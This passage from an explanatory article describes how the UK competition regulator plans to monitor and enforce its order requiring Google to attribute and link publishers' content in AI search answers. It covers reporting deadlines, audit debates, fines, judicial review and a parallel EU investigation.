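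The first report is due by 3 January 2027 and covers the six months to 3 December 2026. The attribution duty took effect on the last day of that period, so the report can describe Google's preparations but say little about its performance. The CMA won't receive evidence from six months under the duty until the second report, due by 3 July 2027.

Most of this will be confidential. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or an edited version on its website, but that requires a further notice. Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start as a baseline for measuring later changes. Google called an audit disproportionate, and the CMA decided that Google's own implementation plan and reports made one unnecessary. The CMA can still commission an outside expert if it becomes concerned.

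The CMA says it may judge whether the attribution rule works by looking at how often AI answers contain links, how many they contain, and evidence of whether users trust them. Longer answers and links to Google's own pages would raise the number of links, and people may trust citations they haven't checked, so Google could do well on these measures even if its answers link to the wrong pages.

The CMA could get better evidence by auditing the links in a random sample of UK answers. It could also use its formal powers to obtain Google's records of which pages the model received, and count how many of those pages got a link. Outside researchers can't see these records.

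To monitor the order as a whole, the CMA plans to track clicks and referrals to publishers, how many publishers opt out, and any deals in which Google pays for content. It also intends to ask publishers what stops them from using the opt-out control. Their answers should help it distinguish publishers that are satisfied from those that feel unable to opt out.

### Fines and new rules

If the CMA suspects a breach, it can demand information, commission an expert report and open an investigation. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, it can order a firm to end a breach and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

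Google is unlikely to be fined that much over attribution, where it only has to take reasonable steps. Breaches of the firmer duties, such as the ban on downranking or the duty to provide click data, would be easier to prove.

Publishers could also keep losing readers even if Google complies fully. The CMA would then have no breach to punish and would have to change the order or impose a new one. It has a legal duty to keep the order under review, and it has said it will watch for changes such as AI agents that search on people's behalf. A new payment rule would need its own consultation and cost-benefit assessment, so publishers could wait a long time for any money.

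Anyone who wants to challenge the order itself has to use judicial review, as the British Copyright Council notes. The court would ask whether the CMA followed the correct process, not whether it chose the best remedy. A publisher would therefore struggle to win a requirement for separate crawlers through judicial review.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, may also add to the pressure on Google to pay publishers. On 9 December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google used publishers' content for AI without paying them appropriately or giving them a workable way to refuse. If the Commission required payment or finer controls in the EU, Google would find it harder to argue that the same measures were impractical in Britain. The CMA has said it will take account of developments elsewhere. Forrest fears that Google could instead present the UK's opt-out to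 other regulators as proof that they don't need anything stronger.
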